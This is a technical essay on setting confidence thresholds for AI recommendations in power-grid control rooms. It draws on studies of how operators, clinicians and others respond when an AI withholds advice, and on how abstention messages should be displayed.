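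Reversibility lowers the *C* of an unsafe action only if the operator can undo the action before it does damage. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition for AI agents on a simulated grid where an overloaded line disconnects after, for example, 15 minutes, and an agent may have to wait the same time before it acts on a piece of equipment again. An agent that opened the wrong coupler could lose the line before it was allowed to close the coupler. In those circumstances, the action should have the *C* of an irreversible one, even though it is nominally reversible.

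The harm done by suppressing a recommendation depends on how much time the operator has left. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) describes what a dispatcher can do without following a recommendation, such as exploring alternatives with another agent or simulating actions by hand. With several hours left, these are real substitutes, so suppressing a recommendation does little harm. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe GridOptions as working within a 24-hour forecast horizon, which often leaves operators that much time. The competition's designers assumed that an operator ideally needs 35 minutes' warning to study a failure properly, and they gave no credit for warnings in the final ten minutes. Within those ten minutes, a suppressed recommendation may have been the operator's only workable remedy.

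But an operator in a hurry also has less time to check a recommendation and is more likely to carry out an unsafe one. Suppose *C* is normally 50. If urgency doubles the harm from showing an unsafe recommendation and multiplies the harm from suppressing a sound one by five, *C* falls to 20 and the best threshold drops from 0.90 to 0.85. If urgency mainly weakens the operator's checking, *C* rises instead. Whether operators should lower the threshold in an emergency therefore depends on which effect is larger.

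The competition also limited warnings through an attention budget. Each warning used one unit, and the budget refilled at 1.5 units a day up to a maximum of three. Chow's rule can account for attention by adding a penalty *a* for reading any recommendation, which makes the cutoff (*C* + *a*)/(*C* + 1). With a *C* of 10, a penalty of 0.5 raises the cutoff from 90.9 to 95.5 percent and the best threshold from 0.80 to 0.85.

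### Separate thresholds for separate actions

One good reason to have more than one threshold is that costs differ from case to case. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) defines the rejection cost as a function of the individual case, so in principle every case can have its own threshold. A control room would more realistically group its actions into a few types, each with its own threshold.

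Suppose half of the 2,000 recommendations concern coupler moves with a *C* of 10, and half concern hard-to-undo actions with a *C* of 50. Suppose also that the scores behave identically in both halves and that each suppressed recommendation adds one unit of cost. A threshold of 0.80 for coupler moves and 0.90 for the other actions gives a total cost of about 1,073. The best single threshold, 0.90, gives 1,179, so separating the types reduces the total by 9 percent. The reduction comes from showing coupler moves that the stricter threshold would have hidden unnecessarily.

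The other reason is that the same score can mean different things for different actions. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) reports that Chow's single threshold no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. If a recommender is overconfident about redispatch but not about couplers, a score of 0.90 means a higher risk of error for redispatch. Engineers could set a threshold for each type of action. They could instead recalibrate the scores for each type, and one threshold would then work for both if the stakes were the same.

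However, each split leaves less evidence for each setting. The band from 0.85 to 0.90 contains seven unsafe recommendations. If one of its sound recommendations turned out to be unsafe, raising the threshold to 0.90 would withhold 24.0 sound recommendations for each unsafe one, down from 27.6, and with a *C* of 25 the best threshold would move from 0.85 to 0.90. Dividing those seven cases among four types of action would leave one or two in each. Separate thresholds make sense when the difference in *C* or calibration is large and there are enough replayed cases of each type to show it. Otherwise a shared threshold is safer and easier for operators to remember.

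### An untuned threshold in defect inspection

In *RobustDefect-LLM*, Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya (2026) describe a factory-inspection prototype trained to sort photographs of steel surfaces into six kinds of defect. The software recommended accepting, reworking or rejecting a piece if its confidence was at least 0.90 and its leading answer was at least 0.10 ahead of the runner-up. Otherwise it sent the case to human review. The researchers chose 0.90 during development to be conservative and did not systematically compare it with other values.

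The software classified 268 of 270 test images correctly, but the confidence threshold of 0.90 sent 237 of the 270 to review. Both errors were among the 14 images with confidence below 0.60. A cutoff of 0.60 would have stopped both errors and sent 12 correct classifications to review, or six for each error stopped. Raising the cutoff to 0.90 sent another 223 correct classifications to review and stopped no further errors.

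That does not make 0.60 the right setting. It looks good only in hindsight, and 223 correct answers in a row are compatible with a true error rate of about 1 percent. The images were also clean. When Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya added mild blur, noise and brightness changes, accuracy dropped from 99 to 88 percent, and with moderate degradation it dropped to 39 percent. They did not report how the thresholds performed on the degraded images. All 33 classifications that passed the threshold were correct, but with so few cases the 95 percent confidence interval for their accuracy extends down to 89 percent.

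The two errors would also have done little harm. In one, the software misclassified an inclusion, a piece of foreign material in the steel, as a pitted surface, but the prototype's rules prescribe rework for both. In the other, it misclassified a scratch as an inclusion, which would have led to rework on a piece that was acceptable under the rules. The same 0.90 threshold applied whether the resulting action was to accept, rework or reject. With errors this minor, Chow's rule would select a much lower threshold unless human review cost almost nothing.

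### What happens after an abstention

Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya count an error as captured once the software sends it to review, and do not measure whether an inspector would correct it. In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026), withheld images are set aside for a radiologist to review, and the evaluation does not count them as diagnosed or correctly classified. A risk-coverage curve describes the cases the system answers and leaves out what people do with the rest.

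The grid calculation fills that gap with the assumption that an operator performs as well when the AI abstains as when there is no AI in the room. At a threshold of 0.90, this applies to 1,100 of the 2,000 situations. Under this assumption, hiding an unsafe recommendation does no harm in the tables, and hiding a sound one only loses the help it would have given.

Operators might instead do worse after an abstention, for example by taking an empty panel to mean that all is well. Suppose this adds a loss to every abstention, whether the hidden recommendation was sound or unsafe. With a *C* of 25, an added loss of more than 0.3 units makes the total loss lower at a threshold of 0.80 than at 0.85. If abstention made operators more careful than they would be without the AI, the best threshold could be higher than the one Chow's rule selects. Only experiments with people can show which of these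 happens.

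## How do operators respond when the AI withholds a recommendation?

The cost tables for the grid assume that operators work as well after an abstention as they would with no AI. Most evaluations of *selective prediction*, the research term for withholding an AI's low-confidence predictions, make the same assumption. Researchers collect answers from people and from the AI separately, then calculate how the pair would have performed if each person had given the same answer after an abstention as they gave alone. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*.

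### Missed treatments in a clinical experiment

The participants, 259 clinicians from nine US states, read cases based on 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure, which has three common causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient can have any combination of these, and each has its own standard treatment. An AI model gave each cause a score from 0 to 100, where scores above 50 meant the cause was likely. The clinicians then made their own diagnosis and chose treatments.

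Each clinician worked through nine cases, the first three without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score and the remaining 134 to see a message in place of some scores. The message said that the model deferred to the clinician. Those 134 first had to confirm they understood that this meant the AI was giving no indication either way.

Jabbour and colleagues did not use a confidence threshold to decide what to withhold. They knew the correct diagnoses, so they picked out 28 of the 135 scores, on which the AI was right only about 10 percent of the time, and hid those. This separated the clinicians' reaction to abstention from the flaws of any particular confidence score. For the 28 affected predictions, the results were:

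| | No AI | AI score shown (mostly wrong) | AI score withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |

Hiding the wrong scores brought unneeded treatments back to the level without AI, but it did not reduce missed treatments. When a patient needed a treatment, the AI's mistake was usually to score the condition as unlikely, so it makes sense that clinicians who saw that score treated fewer of these patients, but clinicians who saw no score treated just as few.

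Jabbour and colleagues suggest two explanations. Clinicians may have taken the abstention to mean that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed that abstentions don't mean this. Or the scores still on the screen may have drawn their attention to the other conditions.

The evidence for this effect has some weaknesses. Accuracy recovered almost completely for diagnosis, the main outcome the researchers had registered in advance. The increase in missed treatments was statistically significant, but the increase in missed diagnoses, from 39 to 46 percent, was not. The cases without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison. The researchers also tested both AI conditions only against the cases without AI, so the difference between 50 and 55 percent is untested.

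Experience with similar tools may reduce the problem. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool, missed treatments rose from 30 percent without AI to 43 percent when the AI abstained. Among the 78 who had used one, they rose only from 35 to 37 percent. But this was an exploratory analysis without significance tests, and only 37 of the clinicians who had used such tools were in the abstention group. Those who had used the tools were also older and more likely to be physicians, so something other than experience with the tools may explain the difference. More medical training did not protect clinicians by itself, since missed treatments rose about as much among physicians as among nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

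An effect of this size could change the best threshold on the grid. With a *C* of 25, an added loss of more than 0.3 units per abstention makes 0.80 a better setting than 0.85. Suppose every abstention concerns a situation that needs action, and operators fail to act in an extra 11 percent of them, matching the increase in missed treatments. The added loss then exceeds 0.3 units if each failure costs more than about 2.7 units, or €5,500 at the earlier rate of €2,000 a unit.

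### Withholding everything or only part

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2022) reports an earlier experiment with a more favourable result. According to Jabbour and colleagues, abstention reduced the harm done by inaccurate AI. Participants in that experiment did a wildlife conservation task and saw either the AI's whole output or none of it, whereas in the clinical experiment the AI could withhold its score for pneumonia while still showing those for heart failure and lung disease.

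The experiments also differed in their tasks and participants, so the contrast doesn't prove that partial abstention caused the missed treatments. But it is a good reason for control rooms to test partial abstention. On the winter afternoon in the running example, the grid has one overloaded line and the recommender proposes one action, so an abstention leaves the panel empty. During a storm, three lines might approach overload at once. If the panel shows remedies for only two of them, the operator could work through those two and get to the third too late.

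### The effect on later advice

An abstention may also change how people treat the next recommendation. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues studied this in an online experiment on personal finance (*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, 2026). They recruited 600 people and analysed the 455 who passed their checks, including a test of whether they understood the instructions.

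Each participant made eight decisions, such as choosing a credit card or dividing up an investment. Every decision had four or five options, two of them good and the rest clearly worse. Participants chose an option, read a message from the AI, and could then switch. They never found out whether their choices were right.

In the abstention group, the AI gave no advice on two of the four decisions in the middle of the session. In the comparison group, it gave advice every time, and on two of those four decisions it recommended a good option other than the one the participant had chosen. On the last two decisions, the AI in both groups recommended a good option that differed from the participant's choice. The researchers counted the advice as accepted if the participant switched to the recommended option.

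Wolczynski and colleagues classed as experts the roughly 30 percent of participants who rated their own financial skill highest, although they had not shown any professional expertise. On the last two decisions, these self-rated experts accepted more of the advice in the abstention group (53.3 percent) than in the comparison group (38.2 percent). The other participants accepted less of it in the abstention group (68.1 percent) than in the comparison group (73.4 percent).

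There is good evidence that abstention affected experts and non-experts differently, since the difference was statistically significant. But the lower acceptance among non-experts was not significant by itself, so abstention may have had no effect on them. The difference between the groups was also no longer significant when the researchers lowered the cutoff to count more people as experts.

These percentages compare separate groups, not the same people before and after an abstention. A further analysis tracked how often self-rated experts accepted advice over the session when their first choice had been wrong. Their acceptance fell from 57 to 41 percent in the comparison group and rose from 61 to 67 percent in the abstention group. Wolczynski and colleagues conclude that abstention mostly preserved the experts' willingness to take advice, which declined when advice came every time. The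 samples were small, and the fall in the comparison group was only marginally significant.

### Why the abstentions were random

Wolczynski and colleagues randomly chose which decisions the AI would abstain on, so that participants would react to occasional abstention and not to a particular rule for abstaining. Every recommendation in both groups named one of the good options, so better advice cannot explain the higher acceptance among experts.

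An AI with a confidence threshold would tend to abstain when conditions are unusual, such as during a storm or just after a change to the network, which may be when operators most need help. Participants in the experiment were told that the AI gave advice when its input would be beneficial, but the decisions themselves would have given them no evidence for or against this. Control room operators would notice a pattern after a few weeks, and might come to resent it or treat an abstention as a warning.

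The researchers attribute the experts' behaviour to workload. People who trust their own judgement have to weigh it against each recommendation, so fewer recommendations mean less work. Self-rated experts in the abstention group rated their mental burden at 2.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.6 in the comparison group. The other participants averaged 2.8 in both groups.

However, the statistical analysis attributes only about 2.3 of the roughly 15 percentage points of increased acceptance to lower workload. Participants also rated their workload after they had finished, so the ratings cannot show that lower workload came before the acceptance and caused it.

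Irritation with the AI might also explain part of the difference between the groups. During the first six decisions, the AI disagreed with participants about three times in the comparison group and once in the abstention group. Wolczynski and colleagues found no sign that experts accepted less advice later if the AI had disagreed with them more often, but they checked this only for the 55 experts in the comparison group. The experiment may therefore have measured relief from unhelpful advice as well as the effect of abstention.

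### Compliance and reliance

The finance experiment measured compliance, which is how people respond to a message, while the clinical one shows what can happen when the system gives no message. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2020) points out that different factors affect compliance and reliance. A single figure for trust can therefore hide differences between the two.

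Alarm designers face a trade-off between operators' reliance on an alarm's silence and their compliance when it sounds. A more sensitive alarm misses fewer real problems, which gives operators a reason to rely on its silence. But it also produces more false alarms, which gives them a reason to stop complying. Raising a confidence threshold, like making an alarm less sensitive, gives operators more reason to comply because the remaining messages are more often right.

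Reliance works differently, because an empty recommendation panel does not mean that all is well. An operator who takes it to mean that the obvious remedy is dangerous will be wrong more often as the threshold rises. At a threshold of 0.70, the recommender withholds 400 recommendations in the replay, of which 264 (66 percent) are sound. At 0.90, it withholds 1,100, of which 909 (83 percent) are sound. An operator who knows the threshold is high should therefore treat an abstention as very weak evidence against the action.

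### False alarms and the "cry wolf" effect

In alarm research, the "cry wolf" effect is the tendency to ignore true alarms, or respond to them late, after many false ones. If low-scoring recommendations had the same effect, a low threshold would make operators more likely to ignore good recommendations or act on them late.

*Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2016) cites several experiments in which people who had experienced frequent false alarms trusted alarms less and ignored some of them. It also cites studies that found that false alarms reduce both compliance and reliance, whereas missed problems reduce only reliance. However, people who can check an alarm against other information tend to do so instead of ignoring it.

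In their own experiment, 72 students searched blurry pictures for the number 3 with an imperfect warning system. They could look at a picture again for a small penalty. When the researchers presented the task as cancer screening, students whose system gave many false alarms often looked again, both after an alarm and after an all-clear. When the researchers presented it as routine tissue sorting, these students checked much less. False alarms therefore made people either more or less careful, depending on how much seemed to be at stake. However, looking again took three seconds, while checking a switching action on a grid could take minutes.

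Field data from air traffic control are less worrying than the laboratory results. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 alerts that warned controllers of aircraft coming too close together, 47 percent of which were false. Among the five facilities compared, those with higher rates of false alerts did not have more ignored alerts, slower responses or more cases of aircraft getting too close. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded.

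This is the best evidence from working professionals, but it comes from observing only five facilities, which may have differed in other ways. Controllers who act before an alert are also watching the traffic themselves, so the alert is not their main source of information. An operator who relies on a recommender to find remedies might react differently.

Other air traffic data show how common false alerts can be. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62 percent of conflict alerts and 91 percent of low-altitude warnings at US en-route centres were nuisance alerts. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), expert reviewers judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts in West African upper airspace to be false. These figures don't measure how controllers respond to false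 alerts.

Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, changed the alert threshold directly. Student pilots watched a display for possible collisions while using a joystick to keep a drifting cursor inside a target rectangle, a stand-in for flying. Twelve pilots had an alert that produced as many false alarms as misses, and another 12 had a more sensitive alert that produced four false alarms for every miss.

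With the more sensitive alert, the pilots responded about a second later in some conditions, a small cry-wolf effect. But they were much better at telling real conflicts from harmless traffic, and their simulated flying improved. Wickens and Colcombe suggest that the delay gave each conflict time to become clearer, though they could not fully explain the size of the improvement. They also warn against applying the result to systems where most alerts are false. In their more sensitive system, about 70 percent were true.

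On the grid, 4 percent of recommendations are unsafe at a threshold of 0.70, and 10 percent are unsafe with no threshold. Both rates are far below the false-alarm rates in these studies, so unsafe recommendations alone seem unlikely to produce a strong cry-wolf effect. Useless recommendations might produce one, because operators could stop reading recommendations if the system keeps proposing to take a line from 97 to 96 percent of its limit. The replay counts all such proposals as sound.

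### When fewer errors make operators less careful

Operators who almost never see an unsafe recommendation may stop looking for one. This is the reverse of the cry-wolf effect, and it can cancel part of the safety gained by raising the threshold. Let *U(t)* be the number of unsafe recommendations shown at threshold *t*, as before, and let *q(t)* be the share of these that operators catch. The number they carry out is

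$$H(t) = U(t)\,\bigl(1 - q(t)\bigr)$$

Suppose that operators catch 60 percent of unsafe recommendations at a threshold of 0.70 but only 30 percent at 0.90, because they have grown used to good advice:

| Threshold | Unsafe shown | Assumed catch rate | Unsafe carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 64 | 60% | 25.6 |
| 0.90, operators equally careful | 9 | 60% | 3.6 |
| 0.90, operators less careful | 9 | 30% | 6.3 |

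Raising the threshold to 0.90 cuts the number of unsafe recommendations displayed by a factor of seven, but the number carried out falls only by a factor of four. The higher threshold is still much safer, because even if operators caught none of them, they would carry out nine unsafe recommendations, compared with 25.6 at the lower threshold.

A smaller increase in the threshold can backfire, however. Raising it from 0.85 to 0.90 reduces the number of unsafe recommendations displayed from 16 to 9. But if the catch rate also falls from 60 to 25 percent, operators carry out 6.75 unsafe recommendations instead of 6.4. The higher threshold reduces that number only if the catch rate stays above about 29 percent.

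The cost calculation also becomes wrong if the catch rate changes. *C* depends on how many unsafe recommendations operators carry out, which the earlier example put at one in ten. If they carry out 40 percent, *C* rises from 25 to 100, and if they carry out 70 percent, it rises to 175. At a threshold of 0.90, the total cost is 1,809 units when *C* is 100, almost the same as with no recommender (1,800), and a clearly worse 2,484 when *C* is 175. An organisation that measures the catch rate at one threshold and assumes it will hold at another could therefore approve a threshold that is worse than having no recommender.

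The catch rates are invented, and none of these experiments measured how they change with a confidence threshold. They could plausibly fall as the threshold rises, because people generally depend more on automation that is more reliable, as Wickens and Colcombe note in their review of earlier work. The unsafe recommendations that remain at a high threshold may also be harder to recognise. An action that overloads an adjacent line is easy to spot, but both the recommender and the operator could miss one that lowers the voltage three substations away.

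But the catch rate could also rise. Operators see 900 recommendations at a threshold of 0.90 instead of 1,600 at 0.70, so they have almost 80 percent more time to check each one. The workload explanation of the finance experiment suggests that some experienced operators would use that time to engage with the advice, though they might not use it to look for errors.

### Measuring trust

Control rooms may learn little about what operators do by asking them whether they trust a new system. In the finance experiment, participants rated their confidence in each piece of advice, and Wolczynski and colleagues found no detectable change in the experts' ratings, even though their acceptance of the advice differed by 15 percentage points.

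The acceptance rate is a better record of behaviour, but it can rise while safety gets worse. Suppose operators in the grid example accept 80 percent of sound recommendations at a threshold of 0.70 and 95 percent at 0.90, with the catch rates given earlier for each threshold. Overall acceptance rises from 78 to 95 percent. A manager could easily take this as growing, well-earned trust, although operators now catch unsafe recommendations only half as often. The finance experiment could not detect this problem because it contained no bad advice to reject.

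In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) divide the avoidable loss in AI-assisted decisions into loss from following the AI too often or too rarely and loss from following it in the wrong cases. They look only at cases where the person and the AI initially disagree, because when the two agree from the start, it is impossible to tell whether the person followed the AI.

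Two operators can have the same acceptance rate but get different results. Suppose each disagrees with the recommender in 100 situations, and the recommender's action is better in 80 of them. The first operator follows it in exactly those 80 and so always takes the better action. The second also follows it 80 times but cannot tell good advice from bad, so they follow it in 64 of the 80 cases where it is better and in 16 of the 20 where it is worse. The second operator therefore takes the better action only 68 times, fewer than the 80 that would come from always following the recommender.

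This measure requires a record of what the operator would have done without the AI. In a simulator, operators can commit to an action before they see the recommendation. On a live grid, this would take extra time, so a control room might do it only in training or for a sample of routine cases.

Douer and Meyer infer trust from behaviour in a different way. In one of their experiments, 60 students inspected rectangles and rejected the ones that seemed too long, helped by a system that showed a red or green light. A student who trusted the system would use a shorter cutoff length for rejecting rectangles when the light was red than when it was green. The gap between the two cutoffs shows how much weight the student gave to the system, so no questionnaire is needed.

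When students who were poor at the task worked with an accurate system, the gap was only about half as large as it should have been. They would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and following the light. Too little trust can therefore do as much harm as too much. With a recommender, the equivalent harm is that operators refuse sound actions, which an organisation will not notice if it counts only unsafe ones.

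### What carries over to control rooms

None of the abstention experiments above took place in a control room. In the formaldehyde simulator, Abbas and colleagues compared working with and without AI support, but they did not compare an AI that abstains with one that always answers.

The clinical experiment is the closest match in some respects, because its participants were professionals making decisions in their own field, where failing to act could do serious harm. But they worked through an online survey, without the time pressure of a ward or a control room, and each saw only six cases with AI. The grid operator also has alarms that continue to signal the overload after the recommender abstains. These alarms should make the problem harder to overlook, but they don't help the operator find a remedy.

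The withheld advice was also worse in the clinical experiment, where about 89 percent of the withheld scores were wrong. At a threshold of 0.90 on the grid, 83 percent of the withheld recommendations are sound. If abstention makes operators less likely to act, that reluctance would occur far more often on the grid for each unsafe recommendation avoided. In this respect, the clinical result probably makes abstention look better than it would in a control room with a high threshold.

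The finance experiment deserves less weight because its sessions lasted about 15 minutes and its participants risked nothing comparable to a blackout. Grid operators are likely to consider themselves experts, so withholding some recommendations might make them more willing to follow the rest. But they work in teams, follow procedures and get to know a system over months, and any of these could change the result.

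A simulator experiment could compare no AI, an AI that always answers, and an AI with a threshold of 0.70 or 0.90. It would need to include unsafe recommendations and measure how many of them operators catch and how quickly operators act after the AI abstains. The main difficulty is that errors are rare at high thresholds. Measuring a catch rate of about 30 percent to within 10 points takes roughly 80 unsafe recommendations. At a threshold of 0.90, one in every 100 recommendations shown would be unsafe, so participants would need to judge about 8,000 in total. Researchers could plant errors more often to save time, but participants would then see more errors than real operators do, and operators may become careless because errors are rare.

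## What should the operator see when the AI withholds a recommendation?

With the threshold at 0.90, the recommender withholds the coupler move on the winter afternoon, and the operator's panel stays empty. The panel would look the same if the network had no problem, if a substation had stopped sending measurements, or if the recommender had crashed. The operator has less information than even the clinicians who missed treatments after an abstention, because they had a message telling them that the AI was deferring to them.

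### Four kinds of silence

Each cause of an empty panel calls for a different response, so each needs its own display:

| Condition | What the panel should show | What the operator does next |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing needs doing | "No action needed", with the time of the last completed check | Continues monitoring |
| Score below the threshold | The forecast problem, marked "recommendation withheld" | Looks for a remedy by other means |
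| Input data bad | "Cannot assess", with the area and the missing measurements | Checks that area on other displays |
| System down | "Recommender offline", with the time it stopped | Works without it and reports the fault |

The software should confirm that the recommender is running and that its data are good before it reports that no action is needed or compares a score with the threshold. If a flow measurement has frozen at 80 percent of a line's limit, the recommender may find no problem while the real flow climbs past 100 percent. Its scores would be equally unreliable, so no threshold setting can make up for the bad data.

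The most dangerous mistake an operator could make is to think the network is quiet when the recommender has crashed. A crashed program cannot report its own crash, so separate software has to watch for it. If the recommender normally checks the network every five minutes, for example, the panel could automatically replace "no action needed" with "offline" after ten minutes without a completed check.

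AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic, intends its grid assistant to alert the operator when data limitations prevent full autonomy, according to Enlit's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*.

The AI can also withhold a recommendation because the recommended action breached a hard limit in simulation. The panel should then read "no safe action found", because the operator could lower the confidence threshold all the way and still see no recommendation.

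Colour alone is a poor way to distinguish these displays. In the formaldehyde simulator, Amazu and colleagues saw a participant press the emergency shutdown button while trying to close a window; both buttons were blue. Using different words, shapes and screen positions is safer.

### What an abstention message should contain

For the coupler recommendation, the message could read:

> An overload is forecast for 18:00, with the line at 104% if the neighbouring line fails. The recommendation was withheld because its score (0.84) is below the threshold (0.90). No remedy is in place. Check coupler and redispatch options; start by 16:45.

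When the AI withholds a recommendation, the operator should see a message showing its confidence score and the current threshold, which together explain why it abstained. They also help an operator who has just come on shift, because a colleague may have raised the threshold that morning. The message should end with what the operator now has to do and by when.

A vaguer message, such as "low confidence in this action", could make the operator think that opening the coupler is dangerous, although most withheld recommendations are sound at a threshold of 0.90. Saying so in the message may not help much, because a similar explanation did not stop the clinicians from missing treatments. Keeping the unsolved problem in view is probably more useful. If three lines approach overload in a storm and the recommender has remedies for two, the third should have its own row in the same list, marked as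 having no remedy.

That row should stay on screen until the forecast no longer shows the overload. Requiring the operator to click "acknowledge" would be a weaker safeguard, because participants in the formaldehyde simulator often overlooked that step. Several also failed to notice the AI's suggestions right away. This is a design argument, so a control room would need to test the wording in a simulator before relying on it.

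In the replay, 95 percent of recommendations that scored between 0.80 and 0.85 were sound. An operator who knows this and reads the message will reasonably want to see the withheld recommendation.

### Showing a confidence level instead

The system could instead show the recommendation with a label such as "strong" or "weak". Alarm researchers call a warning with several such levels a likelihood alarm, because the level indicates how probable the danger is. Marot and colleagues distinguish a passive approach, which attaches a confidence level to every suggestion and leaves the user to act on it, from an active one, which warns the user when confidence is low. They expect that the two approaches may affect trust differently, even though the information is the same.

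Suppose the invented control room replaces its threshold of 0.90 with three levels:

| Level | Score | Shown | Unsafe | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.90 and above | 900 | 9 | 891 |
| Moderate | 0.80 to 0.90 | 400 | 17 | 383 |
| Weak | 0.70 to 0.80 | 300 | 38 | 262 |

Operators have 700 more recommendations to check, of which 645 are sound and 55 are unsafe. Whether showing them is worthwhile depends on how well operators check. In the earlier cost example, carrying out an unsafe recommendation cost €500,000 and missing a sound one cost €2,000. At those costs, showing the moderate level is worthwhile only if operators carry out fewer than 9 percent of its unsafe recommendations (383 × 2,000 divided by 17 × 500,000). For the weak level, the limit is 2.8 percent, so operators who see the "weak" label would have to catch at least 97 of every 100 unsafe recommendations.

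The nearest evidence on graded estimates comes from outside control rooms. Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Missing Pieces*, gave 51 gig drivers a tool that recommended working hours and estimated their earnings. Some drivers saw a single figure and others saw a range from a bad week to a good one. The researchers had expected ranges to reduce trust by exposing the tool's errors, but ranges increased it. Cautious wording made drivers more willing to rely on the tool even when they trusted it little. That would be the wrong effect for a grid operator looking at a weak recommendation, because the label is meant to prompt more checking.

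### Advice on request

Amazu and colleagues recommend hiding AI suggestions at first. The operator would assess the situation, try to solve it, and open the AI's advice only if that failed. They did not test this design, but they recommend it because some participants in their simulator followed the AI and the on-screen procedure at the same time, thought the two conflicted, and stopped using the AI.

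Requiring operators to form their own judgement before they see the AI's recommendation takes time, and the delay matters most in an emergency. Some participants turned to the AI because they had no time to work through the procedure, so making them do that first would have withheld help when they most wanted it. A control room could require an independent judgement when the problem is hours away but drop the requirement when it is minutes away.

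The same idea could be limited to withheld recommendations by putting a "show anyway" button in the abstention message. The threshold would then determine only what appears by default. If operators pressed the button every time at a threshold of 0.90, they would see all 1,100 withheld recommendations, 191 of them unsafe, and the threshold's only effect would be to add a click. The button would also let operators bypass the permitted range unless it were disabled for scores below the lowest approved setting.

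### Several options with evidence for and against

GridOptions, the tool used at TenneT, gives operators a set of strategies to compare. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe this as providing evidence for and against each option, whereas operators can only accept or reject an ordinary recommendation. They say this approach reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance.

Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool for Power Grid Congestion*, recorded how operators work with GridOptions. The operator first looks at the forecast with no remedy applied, finds the congested hours, and checks which lines are overloaded and by how much. The operator adds the tool's strategies to the table only after deciding that something must be done. The operator then compares them, examines the line loadings under the most promising one and, if necessary,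 opens a drawing of the substation to see the exact switching. GridOptions therefore already delays its advice until the operator has studied the problem, which is close to what Amazu and colleagues suggest.

Half of the 20 steps in the whole sequence are for choosing a remedy. Reading and comparing the options takes most of the operator's time, while computing them is quick. The assistant in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* produces its recommendations in under three seconds.

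All eight of the tool's users took part in the evaluation, which is unusually good coverage but still a small sample. Each worked through 11 small tasks in the control room. None failed, and four needed no help. Three later carried out larger tasks and reported minimal workload, but the researchers had picked two of the three for their excellent earlier results. Average trust among the eight was moderate, at 69 out of 100. The test included no poor AI solutions or stressful situations, so although it shows that operators can use the display, it doesn't show that comparing options helps them reject a bad one.

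Another reason to offer alternatives is that the software's model of the grid is incomplete. Bannmüller, Cunat and colleagues (2025) point out that a suggested action may ignore an important constraint or the operator's preferences. Their method generates deliberately different network configurations and refines the set using expert feedback, which improved the suggestions in case studies on two standard test grids. If several options are on the screen, an operator who knows that a coupler is out for repair can move to the next one instead of having to start again.

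The right number of options depends on the time available. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, listened to TenneT operators reason aloud in two control-room sessions. As real time approaches, forecasts become more certain but time pressure increases. The paper proposes a single plan for real-time problems, a set of staggered plans for later the same day, and groups of plans for different weather forecasts a day ahead. Nobody has yet measured how operators perform with these design proposals, but they fit the example well. Four options for six o'clock are useful at two in the afternoon, but at ten to six the operator has little time to compare them.

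### Why an abstention must come early

When the AI withholds a recommendation, the operator has to do more of the work and may have little time for it. *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) gives an example. An operator starts at seven in the morning with two possible incidents in the forecast. The first, expected around half past eight, has only one remedy, which has to be in place beforehand, and the operator has a couple of minutes to decide whether to use it. The second, expected around nine, has three available remedies. Some remedies, such as switching, work quickly, while others, such as starting a nuclear power plant, are slow.

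To be useful, an abstention must appear early enough for the operator to find a remedy and for the remedy to take effect before the forecast problem occurs. Suppose redispatch takes 40 minutes and a proper study takes 35. For an overload forecast for 18:00, the message has to appear by 16:45. If it appears at 17:30, it is too late for redispatch and only switching remains.

A recommendation can fall below the threshold while the operator is studying it, either because the threshold moves or because a new forecast lowers the score, for example from 0.91 to 0.89. If the software then removed it from the screen, the AI would be withholding a recommendation the operator had already half evaluated. It would be better to leave the recommendation on the screen and mark it as now below the threshold.

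### The attention budget

The 2021 competition "Learning to run a power network with trust" scored AI agents on this timing problem. The agents ran a simulated grid and could warn an imaginary operator when they expected to fail. Each warning used one unit of an attention budget capped at three, so an agent with a full budget could send three warnings in quick succession. The budget refilled at 1.5 units a day, so the agent then had to wait 16 hours before sending another.

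A warning counted only if it came between 60 and 10 minutes before the failure, with 35 minutes as the ideal. Marot and colleagues give the score for a warning sent *m* minutes ahead as

$$100\left(1-\frac{|35-m|}{25}\right)\times F$$

where *F* is 1 if the agent named the right one of three areas and 0.67 if it did not. Getting through a week without failure earned 100 points, and failing without a valid warning lost 200. (The published results actually fit a version with the fraction squared, which is more lenient towards small timing errors.) Warnings made up 30 percent of the total score and operating costs the other 70 percent.

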